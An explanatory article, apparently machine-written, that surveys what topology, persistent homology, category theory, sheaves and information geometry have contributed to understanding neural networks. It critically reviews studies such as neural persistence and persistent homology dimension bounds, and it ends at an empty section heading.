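# What topology, category theory, sheaves and information geometry have contributed to understanding neural networks

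## The four formalisms and what was promised

Topology, category theory, sheaf theory and information geometry are four formalisms, or bodies of definitions and theorems, that researchers have used to describe neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence. The first three came from pure mathematics and the fourth from statistics, and neural networks were not built from any of them. The Japanese theorist Shun-ichi Amari was already applying information geometry to networks in the 1990s. Most of the work with the other three dates from after 2014, when deep networks could already recognise images very well but hardly anyone could explain how they did it.

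### Networks, training and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. The input, say the pixel values of a photograph, is a list of numbers, and each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one. Every number in the new list comes from one unit. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the rest alone. So a ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 2 turns the inputs 1 and 2 into 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5. For a whole layer the rule is

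a_new = φ(W · a_old + b),

where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and φ the activation function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. Weights stay put once training is over, while activations change with every input.

Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is; a typical one is half the squared distance between the output and the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

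w_new = w − η · ∇L(w),

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a handful of examples at a time and repeats the step many thousands of times.

Neural networks are surprisingly hard to understand given how simple they are to describe. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce a deep learning system to an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. They point out that an experimenter can inspect all four and record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since millions of numbers interact nonlinearly. They are optimistic about theory but concede that it plays little part in the field's daily practice.

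The generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and on new data, has attracted more mathematics than most puzzles about neural networks. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its training photographs and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. Engineers want a low expected loss on all data from the same source, but training can lower only the average loss on the examples at hand. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes training as minimising this average loss in the hope of reducing the expected loss. Classical statistics suggests that a model with more adjustable numbers than it needs should have a large gap, because it can simply memorise its training examples, but neural networks often have a small one. Researchers normally estimate the gap by holding some examples back from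 training, so a formula that could calculate it from the network alone would save data and help explain why the gap is often small.

### Four kinds of object

Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces and holes it has. Topological data analysis applies this to data, on the hypothesis that "data has shape", as *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* puts it. If a network processes a thousand photographs, the activations of a layer with 50 units form a cloud of a thousand points in 50-dimensional space, which may have pieces and holes of its own. An early essay, Chris Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), explained that layers of one standard type stretch and squash the space without cutting or folding it, provided the weights do not flatten it. In *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), Naitzat,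 Zhitnikov and Lim followed the shape of data from layer to layer, hoping to help explain networks' "breathtaking yet somewhat mysterious effectiveness". Other topologists study the weights instead of the activations, treating the network as a graph with units for nodes and a weight on every edge. Olah later reported, in a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), that a decade of effort had brought little progress, but some researchers remain hopeful. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, a 2026 conference paper, presents attention and residual connections, two standard components of current models, as ways for a network to separate interlocked rings of data.

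Category theory is the study of how things compose. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, where an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C always gives an arrow from A to C. A neural network looks like a natural case, since each layer is a function whose output feeds the next. In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) observed that engineers specify networks in two ways, with no clear link between them. Some start from a constraint, such as requiring the output to shift when the picture shifts, and others start from an implementation, the sequence of operations that the computer carries out. They therefore proposed category theory as the one language that could express both, and hoped to make it "a guiding framework for all of deep learning".

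Sheaf theory describes local data and whether neighbouring pieces of it agree. On a graph, a sheaf specifies what kind of data each node holds and how to compare the data at the two ends of an edge. Graph neural networks process graphs such as molecules and social networks by repeatedly mixing each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. This mixing treats every edge as a sign of similarity, which is wrong for many of the edges in a graph of friends and enemies. Hansen and Gebhart (2020), in *Sheaf Neural Networks*, noticed that the ordinary method already uses a trivial sheaf, in which every comparison leaves the data unchanged, and they proposed richer ones. As datasets with more varied relations emerged, they wrote, "we expect sheaf neural networks to outperform related algorithms". Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf theory*, wrote more broadly that "it seems that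 the power of sheaf theory is universal". Work on sheaf neural networks continues, and the short history in *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026), which introduces a software library for them, covers about a dozen variants, several of them from 2026.

Information geometry treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space, in which two distributions are far apart if they are easy to tell apart from data. Each setting of the weights in a network that outputs probabilities corresponds to one distribution in such a space. Equal changes in the weights can move the network very different distances in this space. For example, suppose a single weight w sets the probability of "cat" to 1/(1 + e^−w). Moving w from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving it from 9 to 10 raises it by less than 0.0001. Plain gradient descent ignores this difference. In *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter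 Spaces* (1996), Amari corrected for it with what he named the natural gradient, and promised that learning is "much more effective if the natural gradient is used". In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), he added that the plateaus where training tends to stall might disappear or become less serious.

### Describing, predicting, building

A formalism can promise to describe a trained network, predict something about it, or help someone build a better one. Naitzat and colleagues wanted to describe networks well enough to explain why they succeed. A topological score that estimated the generalisation gap would be a prediction. Hansen and Gebhart offered a new network and Amari a new way to train one, so their promises were about building. Category theory is harder to place because Gavranović and colleagues describe existing architectures in new terms but hope that a common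 language will help people derive useful new ones.

Keeping the jobs separate matters because evidence for one is weak evidence for another. A faithful description may predict nothing, and a sheaf network may outperform its rivals for reasons that have little to do with sheaves. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an essay defending mathematics in machine learning, expects mathematics to be used less for performance guarantees and fine-grained design, and more for explanation after the fact and high-level choices, such as matching an architecture to the symmetries of its data.

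Bastian Rieck, who works on topological machine learning, instead divides the tools into "observational" and "interventional" ones in *The Better Lesson?*, an essay that mainly defends geometry and topology against the complaint that they do not scale. (Rieck credits the distinction to a colleague, and the 2021 survey quoted above used it.) An observational tool examines a model without changing it. For example, Rieck and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension around each token (a word or part of one) in a large language model's internal space. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which points vary. From these measurements they could tell when further training had become wasteful and when a model was starting to memorise. An interventional tool changes how a model processes data. Rieck's example is a method for graphs that drops the usual passing of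 messages between neighbours and has the model learn functions that measure volume, so that it can use the graph's geometry.

Observational tools are used to describe and predict, and interventional tools are used to build, so the two schemes mostly match. A tool can move between categories, since a score that researchers only monitor becomes interventional when someone adds it to the loss. Interventional claims are easier to check, at least in principle, because researchers can train one model with the tool and one without, then compare them. For an observational tool, it is often unclear what would count as failure.

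### Why a new description is not yet an explanation

All four identifications above are correct. Activations form clouds of points, layers compose, graph data carry a sheaf, and output distributions have a geometry. But these facts alone explain very little about how a network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that anyone who has a trained network already has a complete description of it in its weights, yet still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that this description isn't compact enough. Researchers can vary the few pages of code that define and train a network and apply the same ideas to new problems, but they cannot do this with millions of trained weights.

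*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that, for any input, the step-by-step record of a network's arithmetic is a formal proof that the network gives the output it gives. This explanation is always available but hardly ever good. Restating it in topological or categorical terms improves it only if the new terms are shorter or support some further conclusion. Suppose a topologist finds that the cloud of activations for handwritten zeros has a loop at the second layer and none at the fifth. That finding is a description, perhaps a new one, and it begins to explain something when it supports a claim that could have turned out false, such as that networks unable to remove the loop misread more zeros.

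Successful prediction helps but is not enough to show understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses neural networks as scientific instruments, notes that an accurate model may reflect a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. A formula that accurately predicts a network's test error could also reflect any of these.

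Machine learning researchers have been careless with explanations before. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Its inventors attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a drift in the distribution of activations, but never specified how to measure that drift. Other papers repeated the explanation as common knowledge before some later work suggested it was wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise "mathiness", mathematics that impresses the reader without supporting the paper's main claim, and abstract formalisms are open to that criticism.

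Still, a redescription can prove useful later. The Gradient's essay gives the example of Riemannian geometry, which turned out to provide some of the language for general relativity. It expresses hope for a similar outcome in deep learning, but greater expectations for tools that mathematicians design specifically for networks. A formalism can reasonably be called productive if removing it would also remove a prediction, a method or an explanation, and decorative if removing it would take away only vocabulary.

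### Four experimental checks

Nobody can run that thought experiment directly, but ordinary experiments come close. The simplest check is to compare the new method with a baseline, a simpler or older method that it has to beat. Hansen and Gebhart, for example, compared their sheaf networks with ordinary graph networks of the same depth and width. Such a comparison can mislead if the baseline is set up carelessly. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who showed that a series of published gains credited to new architectures came from better tuning of the training settings. When the networks were compared on equal terms, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

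An ablation removes one part of a method and keeps the rest. Ablating a sheaf network means replacing every comparison between neighbours with the trivial one, which leaves the data unchanged. If accuracy does not drop, the sheaf was not responsible for it. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations because papers often bundle several changes when only one of them matters. They add that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

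For observational tools, the more telling check is comparison with a null model, an artificial case that keeps some properties of the real thing and scrambles the one in question. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) shuffled the entries in the weight tables of trained networks, which preserves every value but destroys the arrangement. A score meant to capture how a network is wired should change when the entries are shuffled.

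Girrbach and colleagues also give an example of a confounder, a third quantity that drives two others and so makes them correlate. They studied neural persistence, a topological measure of a network's complexity computed only from its weights. In single-layer networks, the variance of the weights (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 99% of the variation in neural persistence on each of three image datasets. In the later layers of deeper networks, they found no arrangement of the weights that would affect neural persistence, so it was roughly equivalent to the variance. Anyone who finds that neural persistence tracks test error in such networks therefore has to show that variance does not track it just as well.

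## Counting holes in data as it passes through the layers

Topologists summarise a shape by its Betti numbers, where β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ counts loops and β₂ counts enclosed hollows. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, and filling it in reduces β₁ to 0. Betti numbers don't immediately help with activations, because a thousand activation vectors are a thousand separate points, with β₀ = 1,000 and no holes. Persistent homology joins points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, and records which pieces and holes appear and vanish as that distance increases.

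### Persistent homology on four points

We can build a Vietoris–Rips complex from four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. We choose a scale ε, join any two points that are at most ε apart, and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are there. We fill in tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives by the same rule.

While ε is below 1, there are four separate pieces. At ε = 1, the four sides of the square appear together. Three of them join the four pieces into one, and the fourth closes a loop. Nothing else changes until ε reaches √2 (about 1.41), the length of the diagonals, when every triangle fills in and the loop vanishes.

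| Scale ε | Edges | Filled triangles | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A computer gets these Betti numbers from linear algebra. One matrix, ∂₁, lists which points lie at the ends of each edge, and another, ∂₂, lists which edges border each triangle. With arithmetic modulo 2,

β₀ = points − rank ∂₁ and β₁ = edges − rank ∂₁ − rank ∂₂.

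At ε = 1.2 the ranks are 3 and 0, so β₁ = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1. At ε = 1.5 both ranks are 3, so β₁ = 6 − 3 − 3 = 0.

The usual output is a barcode, which has one bar for each feature. Each bar runs from the scale where the feature appears (its birth) to the scale where it vanishes (its death). The square has three bars from 0 to 1 for the pieces that merged, a fourth that starts at 0 and never ends, and a loop bar from 1 to 1.41. That loop bar is short compared with the one for thirty points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, which would run from 0.21 to 1.73. Researchers usually read long bars as real features and short ones as noise, which makes the method more robust than counting holes at a single scale, where moving one point can change the answer.

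### Why a classifier might have to change topology

Olah's 2014 essay, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, gave a reason to look for holes in data as it passes through a network. The last step of a standard classifier can only divide the space of activations with a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. If the classes are tangled in the input, the earlier layers have to deform the space until a flat boundary can separate them.

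In Olah's example, one class is a small disc and the other is a ring around it. Suppose every layer has two units and uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1. If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, each step of the layer's calculation is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the layer is a homeomorphism and cannot tear the data or glue parts of it together. After any number of such layers, the ring still surrounds the disc, and no line can separate them. If a matrix is not invertible, it squashes the plane onto a line or a point, and parts of the disc land on top of parts of the ring. In both cases the network cannot separate the classes completely, though in Olah's demonstration it still reached about 80% accuracy. A third unit makes the problem easy because the network can lift the disc out of the plane of the ring.

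The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which sends every negative number to zero and so can map different points to the same point. Olah also doubted that the images of cats completely surround the images of dogs, and pointed out that wider networks can easily separate the classes in all of these examples. Even where topology prevents a network from fully separating entangled classes, the network can stretch the part it can't separate very thin and misclassify hardly any points.

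### What Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim measured

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim studied how networks untangle data in *Topology of deep neural networks*, using three artificial datasets with two classes each. The simplest was nine discs sitting in the nine holes of a larger disc, so one class had β₀ = 9 and the other had β₁ = 9. Another contained nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the last had nine nests, each a ball inside a shell inside a larger shell. They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, and kept only those that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

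Ordinary distances were not comparable between layers, since each layer stretches some regions and shrinks others. The researchers therefore linked each point to its nearest neighbours (14 for the discs, 35 for the other datasets) and defined the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest route. They had built the data and so knew the correct Betti numbers of the input. They adjusted the number of neighbours and the scale ε until the procedure gave those numbers, then kept both settings for all later layers. This let them compute homology at one scale instead of many, which they did more than 10,000 times.

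In nearly every network, each class ended up as a single piece with no holes. The Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which occasionally raised them from one layer to the next. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero, came in between. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. Shallow networks left most of the topological change to their final layers, while deep ones spread it out more. Naitzat and colleagues proposed that these differences explain why ReLU outperforms tanh, and why deep networks do better than shallow ones even though a shallow network can in principle approximate any function.

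Those measurements fall well short of establishing that explanation. All the networks in the comparison were almost perfect classifiers, so the experiments can't show that faster simplification leads to better performance, though shallow networks were harder to train successfully, which hints that it might. It is also unclear how tanh could simplify the topology. It has a continuous inverse, so in exact arithmetic it can't merge distinct points. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that it does so through rounding, because a computer stores values very close to 1 as exactly 1. But leaky ReLU also has a continuous inverse, with no flat stretch where rounding could have this effect, and it reduced the Betti numbers faster than tanh did. Either the weight matrices were flattening the data or the procedure was picking up something besides topology.

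The tests on real data were much smaller. They covered handwritten digits, radio signals from stars, banknotes and faults in electric motors. All the networks had ten layers of ten units, so the tests don't show the effect of depth. The digit images have 784 pixels, too many for the computation, so Naitzat and colleagues first compressed each image to 50 numbers. They then trained networks to distinguish one digit from all the others. The table gives their totals of β₀, β₁ and β₂ for the digit 0.

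| Scale ε | Activation function | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| 1.5 | leaky ReLU | 525 | 108 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2.5 | leaky ReLU | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3.5 | leaky ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

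At the smallest scale, the results look just like those for the artificial data. At the largest scale, the zeros form one piece without holes from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of handwritten zeros, so the scale can't be calibrated as it was for the discs and rings. Ballester and colleagues describe a method by Wheeler and colleagues that avoids choosing a scale by condensing each layer's whole barcode into a single measure of complexity.

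### Real gluing and near misses

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, found a way to count holes without measuring any distances between activations. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and within each region it acts as a linear map plus a shift. It can therefore change the topology of the data only by flattening a region or by sending points from different regions to the same place. Beshkov searched for points that the network sends to the same place, glued them together in the original data and counted the holes that remained. (Flattening turns out not to matter if the data inside each region form a convex set, and it was rare in these networks anyway.)

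Beshkov first reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers on all three artificial datasets, using smaller samples. With the gluing method, the numbers fell much more gradually. The difference probably arises because a network can bend a shape until two distant parts almost touch, and persistent homology may then count them as joined. In one of Beshkov's examples, the ends of a curve come close without meeting, and persistent homology wrongly counts a loop.

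Much of the early simplification that Naitzat and colleagues saw was therefore probably geometric. But Beshkov's method ignores regions that contain no data points, so it can miss some gluing and make the fall look slower than it is. It also requires far too much computation for large networks, and the comparison with the 2020 results uses only artificial data.

### Barcodes for language models

Researchers studying language models mostly no longer try to find the correct Betti numbers and instead look for changes in the barcode. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) used a variant called zigzag persistence, which replaces the growing scale with the model's layers. They ran prompts through four open models with 32 layers each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia. At every layer, they took the activations for each prompt's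 last token and linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours. A loop then has a first and last layer instead of a first and last distance. If it lasts for many layers, the prompts around it have kept their relative positions.

They found that the early layers rearrange the prompts quickly and the middle layers form relationships that last. The next layers make only small adjustments, and the last two or three rearrange everything again. This suggested that an engineer might be able to delete the layers that make only small adjustments and get a smaller, cheaper model.

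Gardinazzi and colleagues compared their topological method for choosing which layers to delete with two simpler methods, which directly measure how similar the activations are from layer to layer. All three methods deleted the same number of layers, and the two simpler ones chose the same layers as each other. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the topological method scored higher in five, lower in three and the same in three. Its best result was with Mistral on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the pruned model scored 53.2%, compared with 38.2% for the simpler methods and 62.4% for the full model. With Llama 2 on the same exam, the topological method scored 37.4%, compared with 44.0% for the simpler methods.

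That is a respectable result for a practical method, but it isn't clear that counting holes was the reason for it. A natural ablation would be to ignore loops and count how many neighbours each prompt keeps from one layer to the next. If that picked equally good layers, the homology would be unnecessary.

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed barcodes during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on examples of helpful behaviour, harmless behaviour or both, and measured how much the loops in the activations changed between checkpoints. Most of the change came in an early burst, which peaked around step 20 in one model. The burst also showed up in the movement of the cloud's centre, its variance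 and the average distance between its points, but these simpler measures soon settled down while the loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology can be used to find something that doesn't show up in the simpler measures.

It may, but another of their controls makes this harder to judge. A cloud of random points, matched to the real one in size and dimension, had about 238 loops. If many loops in the real clouds also arose by chance, small random movements of the points could keep the barcodes changing after the important changes are over. The barcodes also did not distinguish the three kinds of training during the early burst. They differed by the end, but Malhotra and colleagues had only one full run for each kind of training in each model, too few for their significance test.

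The clearest topological finding comes from a task with a known shape. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, including transformers (the architecture behind language models), to add numbers modulo a prime, as on a clock with 197 hours. Networks learning this task often "grok", meaning they memorise the training sums quickly but learn to solve new ones only much later. The hours of a clock lie on a circle, and as the transformers grokked, a prominent loop appeared among the vectors that represent the numbers. The longest loop bar grew from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25. When the researchers scrambled 20% or more of the training answers, the transformers did not grok in the time available, and the link between loops and accuracy largely disappeared.

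Here persistent homology found a real structure, but researchers had already found it with Fourier analysis, which breaks the vectors down into waves and also identifies the frequencies that the network uses in its calculation. In the transformers, the loop lagged behind the improvement in accuracy by about 1,000 training steps, so it gave no early warning. No dominant loop emerged on handwritten digits. Tang and colleagues describe persistent homology as a source of descriptive summaries, not mechanistic explanations.

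### A simpler geometric measure

Intrinsic dimension, which Rieck and colleagues used to monitor language models, can't detect loops, since a circle and a straight line both have intrinsic dimension 1. But it is simple to estimate and has so far been more informative about training. In *Less is More* (2025), Ruppik, Rieck and colleagues measure the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x^(−d). On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of cases, while in ten dimensions this happens in about one case in a thousand. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d. For the larger models, they estimated d separately around each of 60,000 tokens, using the 128 tokens nearest to it, and averaged the results.

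One of their models was trained to track what a user wanted during a conversation. Its loss on held-out data reached a minimum after about 7,500 batches of examples, which would normally be a signal to stop training. But accuracy kept rising and the intrinsic dimension kept falling until both levelled off after about 25,000 batches. In another task, recognising emotions, the dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 during the first pass through the training data, then rose slowly to about 8. Held-out loss rose as well, which is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. However, the model was still getting better at recognising rare emotions, so this was not a clear case of overfitting.

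The same pattern appears on the training inputs alone, so an engineer with no labelled data to spare could still use it. But the values depend on the sampling settings and aren't comparable between architectures, so only changes within one model mean much. Convergence and overfitting were also each demonstrated on only one task. In the clock arithmetic experiments, Tang and colleagues saw the dimension fall from 20–25 to about 5 at the same time as the loop appeared, so the dimension alone would have been enough to tell when the network had grokked.

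### What topology leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that topology discards distances and directions, which networks use. A flat boundary can separate a ring from a disc beside it, but not from a disc inside it. The Betti numbers of the two classes, which Naitzat and colleagues tracked, are the same in both cases. *HOLE* (2025), which uses persistent homology to visualise activations, also distinguishes whether a class forms a ring from whether it is separated from the others. Beshkov accepts that a linear classifier doesn't need each class to be simplified, but points out that trained networks often collapse a class towards a single point anyway. This topological change is worth describing, even if it isn't what makes the classifier work.

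Defenders can reply that persistent homology is not pure topology, because it keeps scale. If the sides of the square double, its loop lasts from 2 to 2.83 instead of from 1 to 1.41. Beshkov cites work showing that barcodes also detect curvature and convexity. This reply is only partly convincing, because it gives up much of the original claim that networks work by changing topology, and it raises the question of whether simpler geometric measures would do as well. Barcodes also don't record direction. Rotating the square leaves its barcode unchanged, although a classifier's boundary may now cut the square in a different place.

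In his May 2025 comment, Olah reported little progress with the topological perspective after a decade of trying, though he called it useful in places. He described much more success with treating concepts as directions in the space of activations and tracing the circuits that connect them.

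## Topological scores that were meant to predict generalisation

Researchers can also reduce a barcode to a single number and test whether it correlates with a network's error on new data. Two such scores are neural persistence, calculated from the trained weights, and persistent homology dimension, calculated from the path the weights take during training.

### Neural persistence on nine weights

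In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) treat each layer of a network as a separate bipartite graph, in which every weight is an edge between a unit that feeds the layer and one of the layer's own units. They take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so every edge has a strength between 0 and 1. Then they add the edges from strongest to weakest. Each unit starts as a separate piece. When an edge of strength w joins two pieces into one, they record a bar of length 1 − w. An edge between units that are already connected adds no bar.

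The edges that join pieces make up the graph's maximum spanning tree, which connects all the units without any closed loop and has the largest possible total weight. In the notation of Girrbach and colleagues, the neural persistence of the layer is

NP = (1 + Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the edges of the tree and p is normally 2. A tree has one edge fewer than it has units, and the extra 1 stands for the unit left over. To score a whole network, Rieck's group divides each layer's result by an upper limit for layers of that size and takes the average.

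Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four weights of 1 and five of 0.1. Its six units need five edges to connect them, and the score depends on where the four weights of 1 are.

| Arrangement | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Edges in the tree | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1, 1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | √(1 + 0.81 + 0.81) ≈ 1.62 |
| Chain | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35 |

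In the block, the four strong edges run between only four units, so one of them closes a loop and drops out of the tree. The other two units then join through weak edges. In the chain, every strong edge brings in a new unit, so all four stay in the tree. Both layers contain the same nine numbers and so have the same variance, but their neural persistence differs, so neural persistence can, in principle, detect how a network is wired.

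### Knowing when to stop training

Rieck and colleagues mainly wanted to use their score, neural persistence, for early stopping. Engineers usually set aside validation data and stop training when the loss on it no longer improves. The new rule instead stops training when neural persistence has not risen for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the rule stopped training half an epoch earlier than the usual method and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, on average across 625 settings of the rule. On film reviews it stopped 1.7 epochs earlier and accuracy rose by 0.07 points. The worst result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy fell by 1.13 points, though those networks only reached about 52% anyway.

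They also tried a simpler rule based on the norm of all the weights, a measure of their overall size. It never triggered, which they took as a sign that neural persistence captures information otherwise hidden among the weights. The norm turned out to be the wrong baseline, though the check was sensible.

Girrbach and colleagues found a better one, the variance of the scaled weights. They proved that neural persistence depends mostly on the largest weight in each row and column of the weight table, because the tree always includes each unit's strongest edge. When most weights are small compared with the largest one in the network, their variance is low and even a unit's strongest edge is fairly weak, so neural persistence is high. This is why variance and neural persistence are so closely correlated in the single-layer networks described earlier.

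The arrangement of the weights matters in those single-layer networks. Some pixels are more informative than others, so the large weights cluster, and shuffling them changes the score considerably. In the later layers of deeper networks, shuffling mostly changed the score by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different random start. For each of three datasets, Girrbach's group trained 20 copies of each of 24 deeper designs. Within each set of 20, the logarithm of the weights' variance accounted for between 93% and almost 100% of the variation in neural persistence.

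They then used the variance as a stopping rule. Training stopped between 1.3 and 2.3 epochs later than with neural persistence, and test accuracy was less than 0.02 points higher. For ordinary deep networks, engineers can therefore decide when to stop training without validation data just as well by using the variance, which takes one line of code to compute. Neural persistence does contain extra information about single-layer classifiers, but these are less puzzling than deep networks.

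### An attempted repair

Girrbach's group proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which covers the whole network at once. They first subtract the mean from each layer's weights and divide by the standard deviation. Then, for each pair of an input and an output unit, they rate every path between the two by its weakest edge and keep the highest rating. These ratings form a single table, and the group computes the score from its maximum spanning tree, using the same formula as before.

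The new score no longer follows the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that it remains difficult to assess generalisation, or even convergence, from the weights alone. This is not very surprising, since the weights don't specify what data the network will be given.

Deep graph persistence did better at detecting corrupted images. For this task, the method multiplies each weight by the activation it receives, so the score depends on the data. Given batches of 100 handwritten digits, some of them with random noise added, it detected the noise 79% of the time, compared with 37% for an older method based on neural persistence. Standardising the weights in the older method, an elementary statistical step, raised its rate to 75% with no other change. The whole-network construction without standardisation reached 68%, so either change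 alone brought most of the improvement.

### The dimension of a training path

Persistent homology dimension has a stronger theoretical motivation. A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each training step moves that point. Because training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, the point keeps jittering after the loss has levelled off. Researchers can record a few thousand of its positions as a cloud of points.

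A classical guarantee on the generalisation gap has to cover every network that the architecture could represent, including those that memorise noise, so for large networks it is too weak to be useful. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes guarantees that cover only the parameter settings that training visits. If the training path is low-dimensional, a small number of networks can approximate all those on it, and the guarantee can be much tighter.

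The path may be as jagged as a coastline, so its dimension needn't be a whole number. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), Birdal, Lou and colleagues measure it with the bars for connected pieces. They raise the length of each bar to a power α and add up the results:

E_α = Σ (length of bar)^α.

If n points are spread evenly over a unit square, there are about n bars, each about 1/√n long, so E_α is roughly n × n^(−α/2) = n^(1 − α/2). This grows without limit if α is below 2 and stays bounded otherwise. On a line, the bars are about 1/n long and the change comes at α = 1. The persistent homology dimension of a set is the value of α where this change happens. More exactly, it is the greatest lower bound of the values of α for which a single constant bounds E_α for every finite subset of the set.

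Nobody can check every finite selection, so Birdal's group estimates the dimension from a power law. With α = 1, the sum is the total length of the bars, which should grow like n^(1 − 1/d) for n points sampled from a path of dimension d. They draw samples of different sizes from the recorded positions, plot log total length against log n, and fit a line, whose slope m gives d = 1/(1 − m). For example, if the total length doubles whenever the sample quadruples, m is 0.5 and d is 2. On artificial random paths of known dimension, the estimates were close but slightly too high.

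For real networks, the estimates mostly rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 for batches of 64, 100 and 128 examples. (A rank correlation is 1 if the networks are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.) They also used the score to change training, by adding the dimension of the last 50 or so positions to the loss. A small network trained this way was more accurate on new data, especially at learning rates that otherwise worked badly. They called this a proof of concept. They compared it only with training without the extra term, so a simpler penalty on the jitter might work as well.

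### What the guarantee assumes

Birdal and colleagues also proved a bound. With probability at least 1 − γ, and for large enough n, the gap anywhere on the path is at most

2B √( ((d + 1)(log nL²)² + log(7M/γ)) / n ),

where d is now the dimension of the path and n is the number of training examples. The loss must stay between 0 and B, and moving the weights by some distance must not change it by more than L times that distance. M limits how strongly the path depends on the particular training examples. An earlier bound by Şimşekli and colleagues also required training to behave like a specific kind of random process, and Birdal's group removed that condition.

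With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, 95% confidence, and both L and M set to 1, a dimension of 2 limits the gap to 0.17 and a dimension of 3 limits it to 0.19. These would be respectable guarantees, but M = 1 means that the path doesn't depend on the training data at all, so the network has learned nothing. If log M reaches 12,500, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. This could happen if the path carried only about two kilobytes of information about its training set, which is very little for a network with millions of weights.

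So the theorem can be true even if the dimension has almost no influence on the actual generalisation gap. Experiments are needed to test whether low-dimensional paths go with small gaps in practice.

### Learning rates, bad starts and wider networks

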